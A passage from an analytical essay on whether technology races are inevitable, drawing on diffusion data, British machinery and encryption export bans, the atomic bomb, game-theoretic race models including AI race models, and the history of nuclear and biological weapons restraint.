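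Gaps between countries in their use of a technology tend to narrow. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, estimates that the gap for a typical technology closes at an average rate of 4% a year, which would halve it in about 17 years. Countries have converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones. But the ranking of countries is very similar from one technology to the next, so the same countries are usually late.

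The race argument's conclusion that everyone will have a technology can therefore be true decades before everyone has the power that goes with it. A country with a few thousand telephones in 1900 had adopted the telephone, but it had not gained as much power from it as the United States had.

### Money, organisation and industry

Horowitz developed adoption capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread faster than others. In his theory, the speed depends on how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military. The need for organisational change slows the spread if the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main job or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

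His example of a leader that failed to change is the British navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it expected carriers to supply spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare, and Britain did not get the main advantage from its invention.

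Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons has become much harder because weapons have become more complex. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, had obstructed research on the turbines it needed. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had far more access to foreign technology than Germany did, and it spied extensively. Twenty years later, Gilli and Gilli judged that its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22.

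They point out that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American fighter, so any one defector could reveal only a fraction of what the whole group knew. Small errors also matter, since three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar.

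The argument explains convincingly why copying takes longer, but equal performance is a demanding test of whether a country has caught up. A country can gain a lot from slightly worse aircraft if it can build enough of them. China has since produced its J-20 stealth fighter in the hundreds, and in December 2024 it flew two newer designs. So a country that is twenty years behind in quality may be much less far behind in military power.

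Ding and Dafoe look at general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and need many other inventions and changes to be fully effective. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

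Armed forces were slow as well. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

Horowitz thinks that military technology that comes from commercial technology may spread quickly between countries and narrow the gap between them, but he also describes conditions under which it would not. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country that buys one dynamo has not yet electrified its army. They expect a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, to favour countries with many firms and engineers who already work with it.

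Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. Russia's electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and Russian forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904. But Russia had few electrical engineers and a weak electrical industry. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans intercepted detailed marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. They infer from this that general backwardness was not the main reason Russia fell behind in electricity.

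This is a single, imperfect comparison, since Russia's submarines also suffered when the war cut off German engines. Still, it suggests that the disagreement with Horowitz is partly about what counts as having a technology. Basic access can spread in a few years while full use takes decades. In that case, a leader can publish everything it knows and still stay ahead for a long time.

### Attempts to stop the spread

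Governments have often tried to lengthen their lead by law or secrecy. The best-known attempts mostly failed, but we can't infer from them how often such attempts fail overall. Some secrets have lasted, such as the recipe for Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemies. The empire guarded the recipe so well that nobody knows it today.

#### British machinery

In 1696 Parliament banned the export of machines for knitting stockings, and during the eighteenth century it extended the ban to many other textile and metalworking machines. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824. In August 1843 William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, asked Parliament to repeal what remained. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he called the ban "nugatory" in practice. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately, and the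 list of prohibited machines left out valuable new ones. Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to stress the failures, but the historian David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), which draws on the government's own records, similarly concludes that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce.

The block on cotton-spinning technology lasted roughly fifteen to twenty years. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769. A mill near Düsseldorf was using the design by the mid-1780s, and Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, had it running in Rhode Island in 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, and his sons began building spinning equipment in Belgium in 1799, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*.

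The delay probably helped British manufacturers for a while, but later the ban made little difference to their rivals' costs. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50% more for machinery than British ones, and by 1843 paid 20–30% more. Some opponents of repeal themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced. At that share, even the 50% premium would have added only about 2.5% to a foreign manufacturer's costs.

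The ban also created competitors. Belgian machine-makers took orders that British firms could not legally fill, and their exports grew from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. Lack of access to British machines can't explain most of the income gap between Britain and poorer countries. Juhász and Steinwender note that only a few countries had caught up with British incomes by the eve of the First World War, seventy years after the ban was repealed.

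#### Strong encryption

The American export controls on encryption in the 1990s applied to a technology that anyone could copy almost for free. Software companies could generally export only weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995, a French researcher took eight days to break one.

Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the country over the internet. The government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The law allowed people to export printed books, so his supporters later printed the program's code, shipped it to Europe and scanned it into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign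 encryption products from 35 countries.

The five-year collapse that Barnett and colleagues describe fits the Clipper Chip, which the government announced in 1993 and had effectively abandoned by 1996. But the export limits lasted until January 2000, when the government lifted most of them. These controls did almost nothing to stop determined foreign users from getting strong encryption, but they delayed its mass use by keeping it out of the standard foreign versions of American browsers for several years. This presumably made ordinary messages easier for intelligence agencies to read. The controls also harmed security long after they were lifted. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, which attackers could exploit.

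Secrecy had been slightly more effective at containing the ideas behind this software. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. They told no one outside the intelligence world, but the Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman reached the idea independently and published it in 1976.

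#### The atomic bomb

The United States guarded the atomic bomb far more closely than encryption, and the bomb was easier to control because building one requires scarce material and huge factories. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed from their silence that they were working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin.

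Spies inside the Manhattan Project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed detailed designs to Moscow. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that a bomb would work, which may have been the most useful fact of all. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb of 1945. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the country would probably still have had a bomb by the early 1950s.

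Uranium was the harder obstacle. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's supply of good ore, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. He underestimated both Soviet industry and how much ore the Soviet Union could get. Soviet forces seized uranium in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet Union later mined it at home, in East Germany and in Czechoslovakia. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had made a much more accurate estimate in 1944, when they warned that another country could catch up in three or four years.

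The four-year American nuclear monopoly was too short for the small stockpile to matter much. A few more years could have made it matter much more, because the stockpile grew from around 200 weapons in 1949 to more than 1,000 by 1953. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

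## Working out whether rivals have reason to race

The Soviet Union had strong reason to end the American nuclear monopoly, but an advantage does not always give rivals a reason to race. Two states may both see that a technology would help whichever had it alone, and still both prefer that neither builds it. Each may then decide whether to build based on what it expects the other to do. Rivals are sure to race only when building is the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

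### Three games in one payoff table

To check whether rivals have reason to race, game theorists use a payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace compares three two-player games. Each player owns ten units, and building costs one. In the first game, the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the second, the suicide race, both players lose everything if either one builds. In the third, building may destroy everything, and if it doesn't, the rules of the arms race apply.

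All three are the same game with different values of p, the probability of destruction, which is 0 in the arms race and 1 in the suicide race. A player who builds alone loses 1 for building, then either loses another 10 (with probability p) or gains 10 (with probability 1 − p), so the expected payoff is −1 − 10p + 10(1 − p), or 9 − 20p. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each expects −1 − 10p. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10, whether to the disaster or to the rival.

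| What happens | Payoff to one player | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 9 − 20p | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 − 10p | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, building is better than holding back when 9 − 20p is more than 0, which means p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10p is more than −10, which means p is below 0.9.

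If p is below 0.45, each player should build regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up worse off than if neither had built, but neither can improve its own position by stopping. Above 0.9, neither should build, even if the other does. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each should match the other's choice. Grace works through p = 0.5, which falls in this range.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would fall in the middle range, a situation it calls a trust dilemma. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides build and one in which neither does. Both sides prefer the second, but a side that holds back while the other builds gets the worst result.

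The trust required varies greatly within the range. If a player thinks the rival will build with probability q, it gains 9 − 20p + 10pq by building instead of holding back. This is positive when q is more than 2 − 0.9/p. At p = 0.5, a player should build if it sees more than a 20% chance that the rival will. At p = 0.6 the figure is 50%, and at p = 0.8 it is almost 90%. So restraint is fragile when the danger barely makes it worthwhile, but becomes fairly robust as the danger becomes extreme.

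### What the thresholds depend on

Grace made up the payoffs, as she says herself, and the thresholds move a long way when the payoffs change.

If a sole builder could take only 2 units from its rival instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8% and the upper one from 90% to 50%. A race is therefore unavoidable in fewer cases when the relative advantage is smaller, so it helps to estimate premise 3 before drawing up the table.

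In Grace's game, a player loses no more from destruction than from robbery. If the loss from destruction were 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90%. A player whose rival is going to build anyway faces the same probability p of disaster whether or not it builds too, so the size of the disaster cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on this cancellation. It finds a "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Grace's players do the same at p = 0.5 if each is convinced that the other will build.

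The cancellation depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder has an independent chance p of destroying everything, the upper threshold falls from 90% to 68%. If the disaster also counts as a loss of 100, the upper threshold falls to about 9%, barely above the lower one, so fear of a rival almost never changes the decision. Grace's assumption fits a design with a flaw that every copy shares better than it fits laboratories that might each leak a pathogen, which are closer to the independent version.

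The two sides may also have different amounts to lose. Suppose one player has 10 units, the other has 2, and p is 30%. The rich player would hold back if the poor one did. But the poor player has little to lose and a lot to take, so it builds whatever the rich one does, and the rich player then does better to build as well. Disagreement about the danger has a similar effect. If one side thinks p is 30% and the other thinks it is 60%, the more optimistic side builds regardless and the other follows.

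Racing can be a mistake even against a rival who is certain to race. In a more detailed model, Grace lets players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into speed, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of any safety work one player does also benefits the other. The other player does best to put everything into safety, although that reduces its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. It gains more from making the rival's AI safer than from a chance of winning with unsafe AI.

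### How dangerous a race becomes

In Grace's three games p is fixed, but racers can make a technology more dangerous by taking less care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this for teams competing to build the first AI, and noted that the model also fits other technologies.

Each of n teams has a level of skill, set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The technology works with probability s, where s is the winning team's caution, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

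When teams do not know even their own skill, a team that reduces its caution s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, and it wins one time in n, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full caution. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, two teams choose a caution of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

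Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum:

| μ | Teams | Nobody knows any skill level | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
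| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A race is safer when the technology depends more on skill, because cutting corners then gains a team less. Less enmity also lowers the risk. When the importance of skill (μ) is 1, halving enmity (e) cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero for two teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own. More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to cut corners.

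Surprisingly, disaster can be more likely when teams know each other's skill. A team that knows only its own skill gambles when it is weak, so a disaster requires every team to be fairly weak. If teams also know their rivals' skill, the leader gambles when the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. When enmity is lower, however, sharing this information can be safer.

No team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can decline to build. The model therefore describes how dangerous a race would be once it had started, and can't be evidence that one will happen. It may even be a reason to expect restraint, because actors who foresee that racing would raise the danger to 80% have more reason to stay out than actors who think whoever builds the technology will be careful.

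### What later models changed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a team with a lower score can win. They call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than secrecy only if the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, openness is safer, because a state close to its rival gains less by cutting corners. In their model, the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster, which raises the risk because each state bears only part of the consequences of its own caution.

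They illustrate decisiveness with the early work on nuclear fission. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the Americans were keeping their work secret, and spending was about to rise steeply. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have caused much the same change anyway.

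*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. It finds that a close race can be less dangerous than one in which a rival trails. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is still fairly capable, the laggard will gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, is more likely to leave the technology alone.

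They also find that making a technology safer may not reduce the overall danger, and can even increase it, because states become more willing to use the technology. The same can happen in Grace's game. At p = 0.5, two players who trust each other hold back and face no risk. If safety research reduces p to 0.4, each player does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and face a 40% chance of losing everything.

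The most recent models let rivals respond to each other as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither firm would want to depart. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Under pacing, firms that are level wait for safety knowledge to catch up. When the risk is in between, either pattern can happen. Grace's much simpler model has the same three ranges.

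The model can also be used to calculate when the firms would want an agreement. Suppose that racing together raises each firm's profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half the top speed of development. Pacing would then reduce growth to 10% a year. If the risk is constant, both firms would prefer pacing only if racing carried at least a 10% yearly chance of disaster. Below that, they race because they prefer the faster growth despite the risk, and better communication wouldn't change their choice. Other people might still object, since the firms in the model count only their own profits.

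In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing about rivals often increases the danger. The results differ because the teams in that model must build, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stop, and can use it to check that their rival has stopped too.

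Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states with different capabilities and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possibilities: a forced race, a mutual pause, a trust dilemma, and a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. A forced race is most likely when the two states have nearly equal capabilities. A mutual pause becomes more likely as the loss from a catastrophe grows relative to the gain from winning.

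That conclusion seems to conflict with the "suicide region", where how bad a catastrophe would be makes no difference. Grace's table suggests how both can be right. The harm doesn't affect the choice of an actor that is sure its rival will build anyway, but it counts in full for an actor that thinks the rival might hold back. So the practical disagreement is about whether the actor could influence its rival's decision.

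*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because the laggard would lose the shared knowledge if it cheated. The number of actors may also matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

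These results are all deduced from assumptions, so they mainly help a forecaster see what to find out: how decisive a lead would be, how much each side would mind losing, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and whether a second builder adds to the danger.

### Racing against a rival who is not there

Actors respond to what they believe about their rivals, and two of the best-known races of the twentieth century began with false beliefs.

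The Allied atomic bomb project started largely from fear of a German one. But by the summer of 1942, when the American project was just beginning in earnest, German officials had concluded that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest reactor programme. By 1944 the American project was taking up 0.4% of US GDP, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They also think uncertainty about German progress helps explain why the project put speed ahead of safety, even though the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be very unlikely, but some of the scientists still worried about it until the first test.

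In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work in the United States did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project because of the German threat, left Los Alamos at the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay he recalled that many others stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled hearing General Groves say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

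Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first atomic bomb test took place in July. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

The episode is awkward for both sides of the argument. There was no race after 1942, so a correct view of Germany might have prevented or at least postponed the American project. But once the project existed, the Americans had other enemies and other motives for continuing it, even without a German rival, and any motive is enough for premise 2.

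In the missile gap, the rival existed but was much weaker than it claimed to be. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that he wanted the Americans to think they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs helped settle the matter. In 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union four.

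The Americans kept building after they learned this, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Their mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to start a race, because the Soviet Union was now behind and had good reason to build. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that no rival responded with a programme of its own. Its neighbours could hardly have built a bomb in any case, but the secret weapons still set off less competition than the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had hundreds more missiles than it did.

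Anyone who claims that a rival is racing should be able to say how they know and whether their source gains from the claim. The US Air Force, which produced the most alarming estimates of Soviet missiles, would also operate most of the American ones. Inspections and satellites can remove a reason to race, most reliably if they come before a programme has gained its own supporters.

### "Someone else will build it, so I may"

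People often conclude from the race argument that if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, they do no harm by building it themselves. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that another chemist will take the job if he refuses.

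Glover thinks the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway is hard to rebut for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, though most people distrust it because a hired killer could use it too. Asking "what if everybody did that?" does not help much, because a scientist who uses the excuse can reply that he recommends the job only to people whose refusal would change nothing, and if all of them accepted, the result would be the same. The excuse is stronger if the replacement would be worse. A careful builder who stays out may leave the field to a reckless one, and some people justify joining a race they wish had never started this way.

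The argument holds only if somebody else is nearly certain to build the technology. If it would do 1,000 units of harm and there is a 90% chance that somebody else will build it, going ahead still adds 100 units of expected harm. That 90% may also depend on other people who are reasoning in the same way. Ten laboratories might all carry on because each correctly expects the others to, even though each would be willing to stop if the other nine did.

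Even when another developer is certain to replace one that stops, the technology may arrive later. Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as worthless. A weapon that kills a thousand people a year will kill two thousand more if it arrives two years sooner. Delay also gives others time to prepare defences or learn how to make the technology safe. If the chance of a second discoverer appearing is 10% a year, the figure Clancy used for an important idea, the average wait would be ten years.

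One employee among many will usually speed up a project very little. Glover answers arguments from small effects with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the harm done by any one bandit, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total. By the same reasoning, if a thousand engineers together bring a weapon forward by a year, each has brought it forward by about nine hours. That is a real harm, though an engineer with a family to feed could reasonably ask how much to give up to avoid it.

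Glover puts more weight on side effects. If the scientist turns down the weapons job, he could do useful research instead, which the person who takes the job might not otherwise have done. Accepting would make the work more respectable among colleagues who value his judgement, while refusing on principle would discredit it a little and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects can also be self-reinforcing, as when a few people abandon a currency and others then lose confidence in it.

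Rotblat's departure shows how much the influence of such an example depends on other people knowing the reasons for it. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with the other scientists, who heard that he had left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. His example therefore could not influence them, and the project went on without him. Later he spoke publicly, helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

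Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might do slightly more good than harm by taking the job. Some people would still refuse, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. Glover admires people who live by this principle but doubts that it is a sound guide, because others may suffer so that the refuser can avoid taking part in evil. Whether readers agree with him will depend on whether they think morality is only about results.

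Talk of inevitability can also help bring about what it predicts. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace warned that describing AI as an arms race strengthens the story that researchers and investors need to pursue their own interests. In her game, when p = 0.5, a player should build once it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will. If experts announce that the technology is inevitable, and each player's estimate rises from 10% to 30%, both will build and the experts will appear to have been right. If p were 0.3, the announcement would change nothing, because both players would have built anyway.

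## Checking the forecast against technologies that were held back

Theory alone can't settle premise 5, because rivals can have good reason to hold back and still fail to do so. The historical record can show how often people who could build a technology, and had reason to want it, didn't build it. If premise 5 usually holds, such cases should be rare or short-lived.

Grace thinks people often hold back valuable technologies. She lists about ten kinds of technology that she guesses would be valuable and that people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics, including gene drives, fracking and new recreational drugs. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought." Barnett and colleagues look at some of the same examples and conclude that people gave up only technologies they could easily do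 without, or ones whose benefits would have come too slowly to matter.

### A coding scheme

Deciding between these readings requires asking the same questions about every case. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, collects cases of restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This rule leaves out self-interested restraint, as when a government drops a weapon that could infect its own troops. Self-interested restraint counts equally against the race argument's forecast, so a test of premise 5 should include it and record the motive.

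1. Did an actor able to build the technology want it?
2. Did that actor expect an advantage over its rivals within about ten years?
3. Was there a substitute that did nearly the same job at nearly the same cost?
4. What held the actor back?
5. Has nobody built it, did it arrive late, do only some able actors have it, or did somebody build it in secret?

The answers to questions 2 and 3 should come from what people believed before they knew the outcome. The ten-year limit is arbitrary, but fixing a limit prevents people from moving it to save a theory. Coding the first builder separately from later ones also helps.

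### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology. Nobody stopped the first country from building them, and most experts then expected many others to follow. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, the overwhelming majority of which treated further spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Canada was arguably already an exception, since it had taken part in the wartime project and had its own reactors.

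On 21 March 1963, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were six in 1970 and six in 1975, or seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test explosion counts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

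Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast was what he feared would happen without one. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground. So it isn't quite fair to call the forecast wrong, since a warning can prompt people to prevent what it describes.

A secret study that Kennedy had received a month earlier is easier to check because it named countries. According to Asterisk, it listed eight more states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Two of them did, India and South Africa built it later, and the other four, half the list, never have. The list included four of the six countries that have acquired the bomb since 1963, but missed Pakistan and North Korea.

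*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary of the paper gives sixteen launches, which shows how much these counts depend on judgement. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) looked at capacity instead of interest. They found that a different set of 31 countries became able to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, and that ten of those built arsenals.

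About a third of the countries that explored building nuclear weapons got them, but nearly 60% of those that launched a programme did. The higher figure is the better guide to premise 2, because that premise requires an actor to want a technology enough to pay for it, and a feasibility study costs little. Most restraint came early, before there were staff with jobs and a budget to defend. This early restraint still matters, since some governments probably stopped at the exploratory stage only because they foresaw that a full programme would damage their foreign relations.

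The Asterisk essay gives four reasons that so few countries went ahead. The superpowers protected allies on the condition that they not acquire the bomb. Exporting countries restricted the sale of equipment for making enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that limit how fast anyone can build a bomb. Countries that tried anyway risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites. Finally, most governments came to regard having the bomb as illegitimate. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, now has about 190 members.

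The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. It had no effective way to verify compliance, and France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out. Exporters tightened their rules only after India's nuclear test in 1974, and inspectors gained wider powers only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. An observer in 1970 would have had little reason to expect the treaty to last.

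South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also handed over the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s, but Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* does not count them as former possessors because they never had operational control of the weapons. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has probably made other governments less willing to give up nuclear weapons.

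#### The state of arms limits in 2026

States have had more trouble limiting how many nuclear weapons each possessor has. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 between them at the end of the Cold War, according to Asterisk. SIPRI estimates that the whole world had 12,187 in January 2026, but it expects the total to start rising as the two largest nuclear powers dismantle old warheads more slowly and deploy new ones faster. China has around 620 and is adding to them faster than any other country. France announced in March 2026 that it would also increase its arsenal.

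New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). President Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but China objects that its arsenal is much smaller. In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is much less than agreeing to limit warheads.

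Nuclear powers have also turned down particular weapons. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas mentions the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, the radioactive "death dust" that three countries considered and abandoned, and an American cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet. The United States cancelled the missile in 1964, partly because it would have spread radiation along its path and partly because ballistic missiles did the job better. Russia later took up the idea of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and, SIPRI notes, claimed in 2025 that its Burevestnik had flown more than 14,000 kilometres. The American decision didn't stop the idea for good, but about sixty years passed before anyone claimed such a flight.

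### Biological weapons

The United States had a germ weapons programme from 1943 until 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced it. Trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could work and that an aircraft could spread disease or toxins over a very large area. But germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack.

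Some of Nixon's advisers also argued that germ weapons were far cheaper than nuclear ones, so by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it. A country that leads in an expensive weapon has reason to suppress a cheap one that would narrow its lead. In the replacement model, germ weapons had a negative *s* for the United States, so giving them up was in its own interest.

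The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined, but the convention has no inspectors. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

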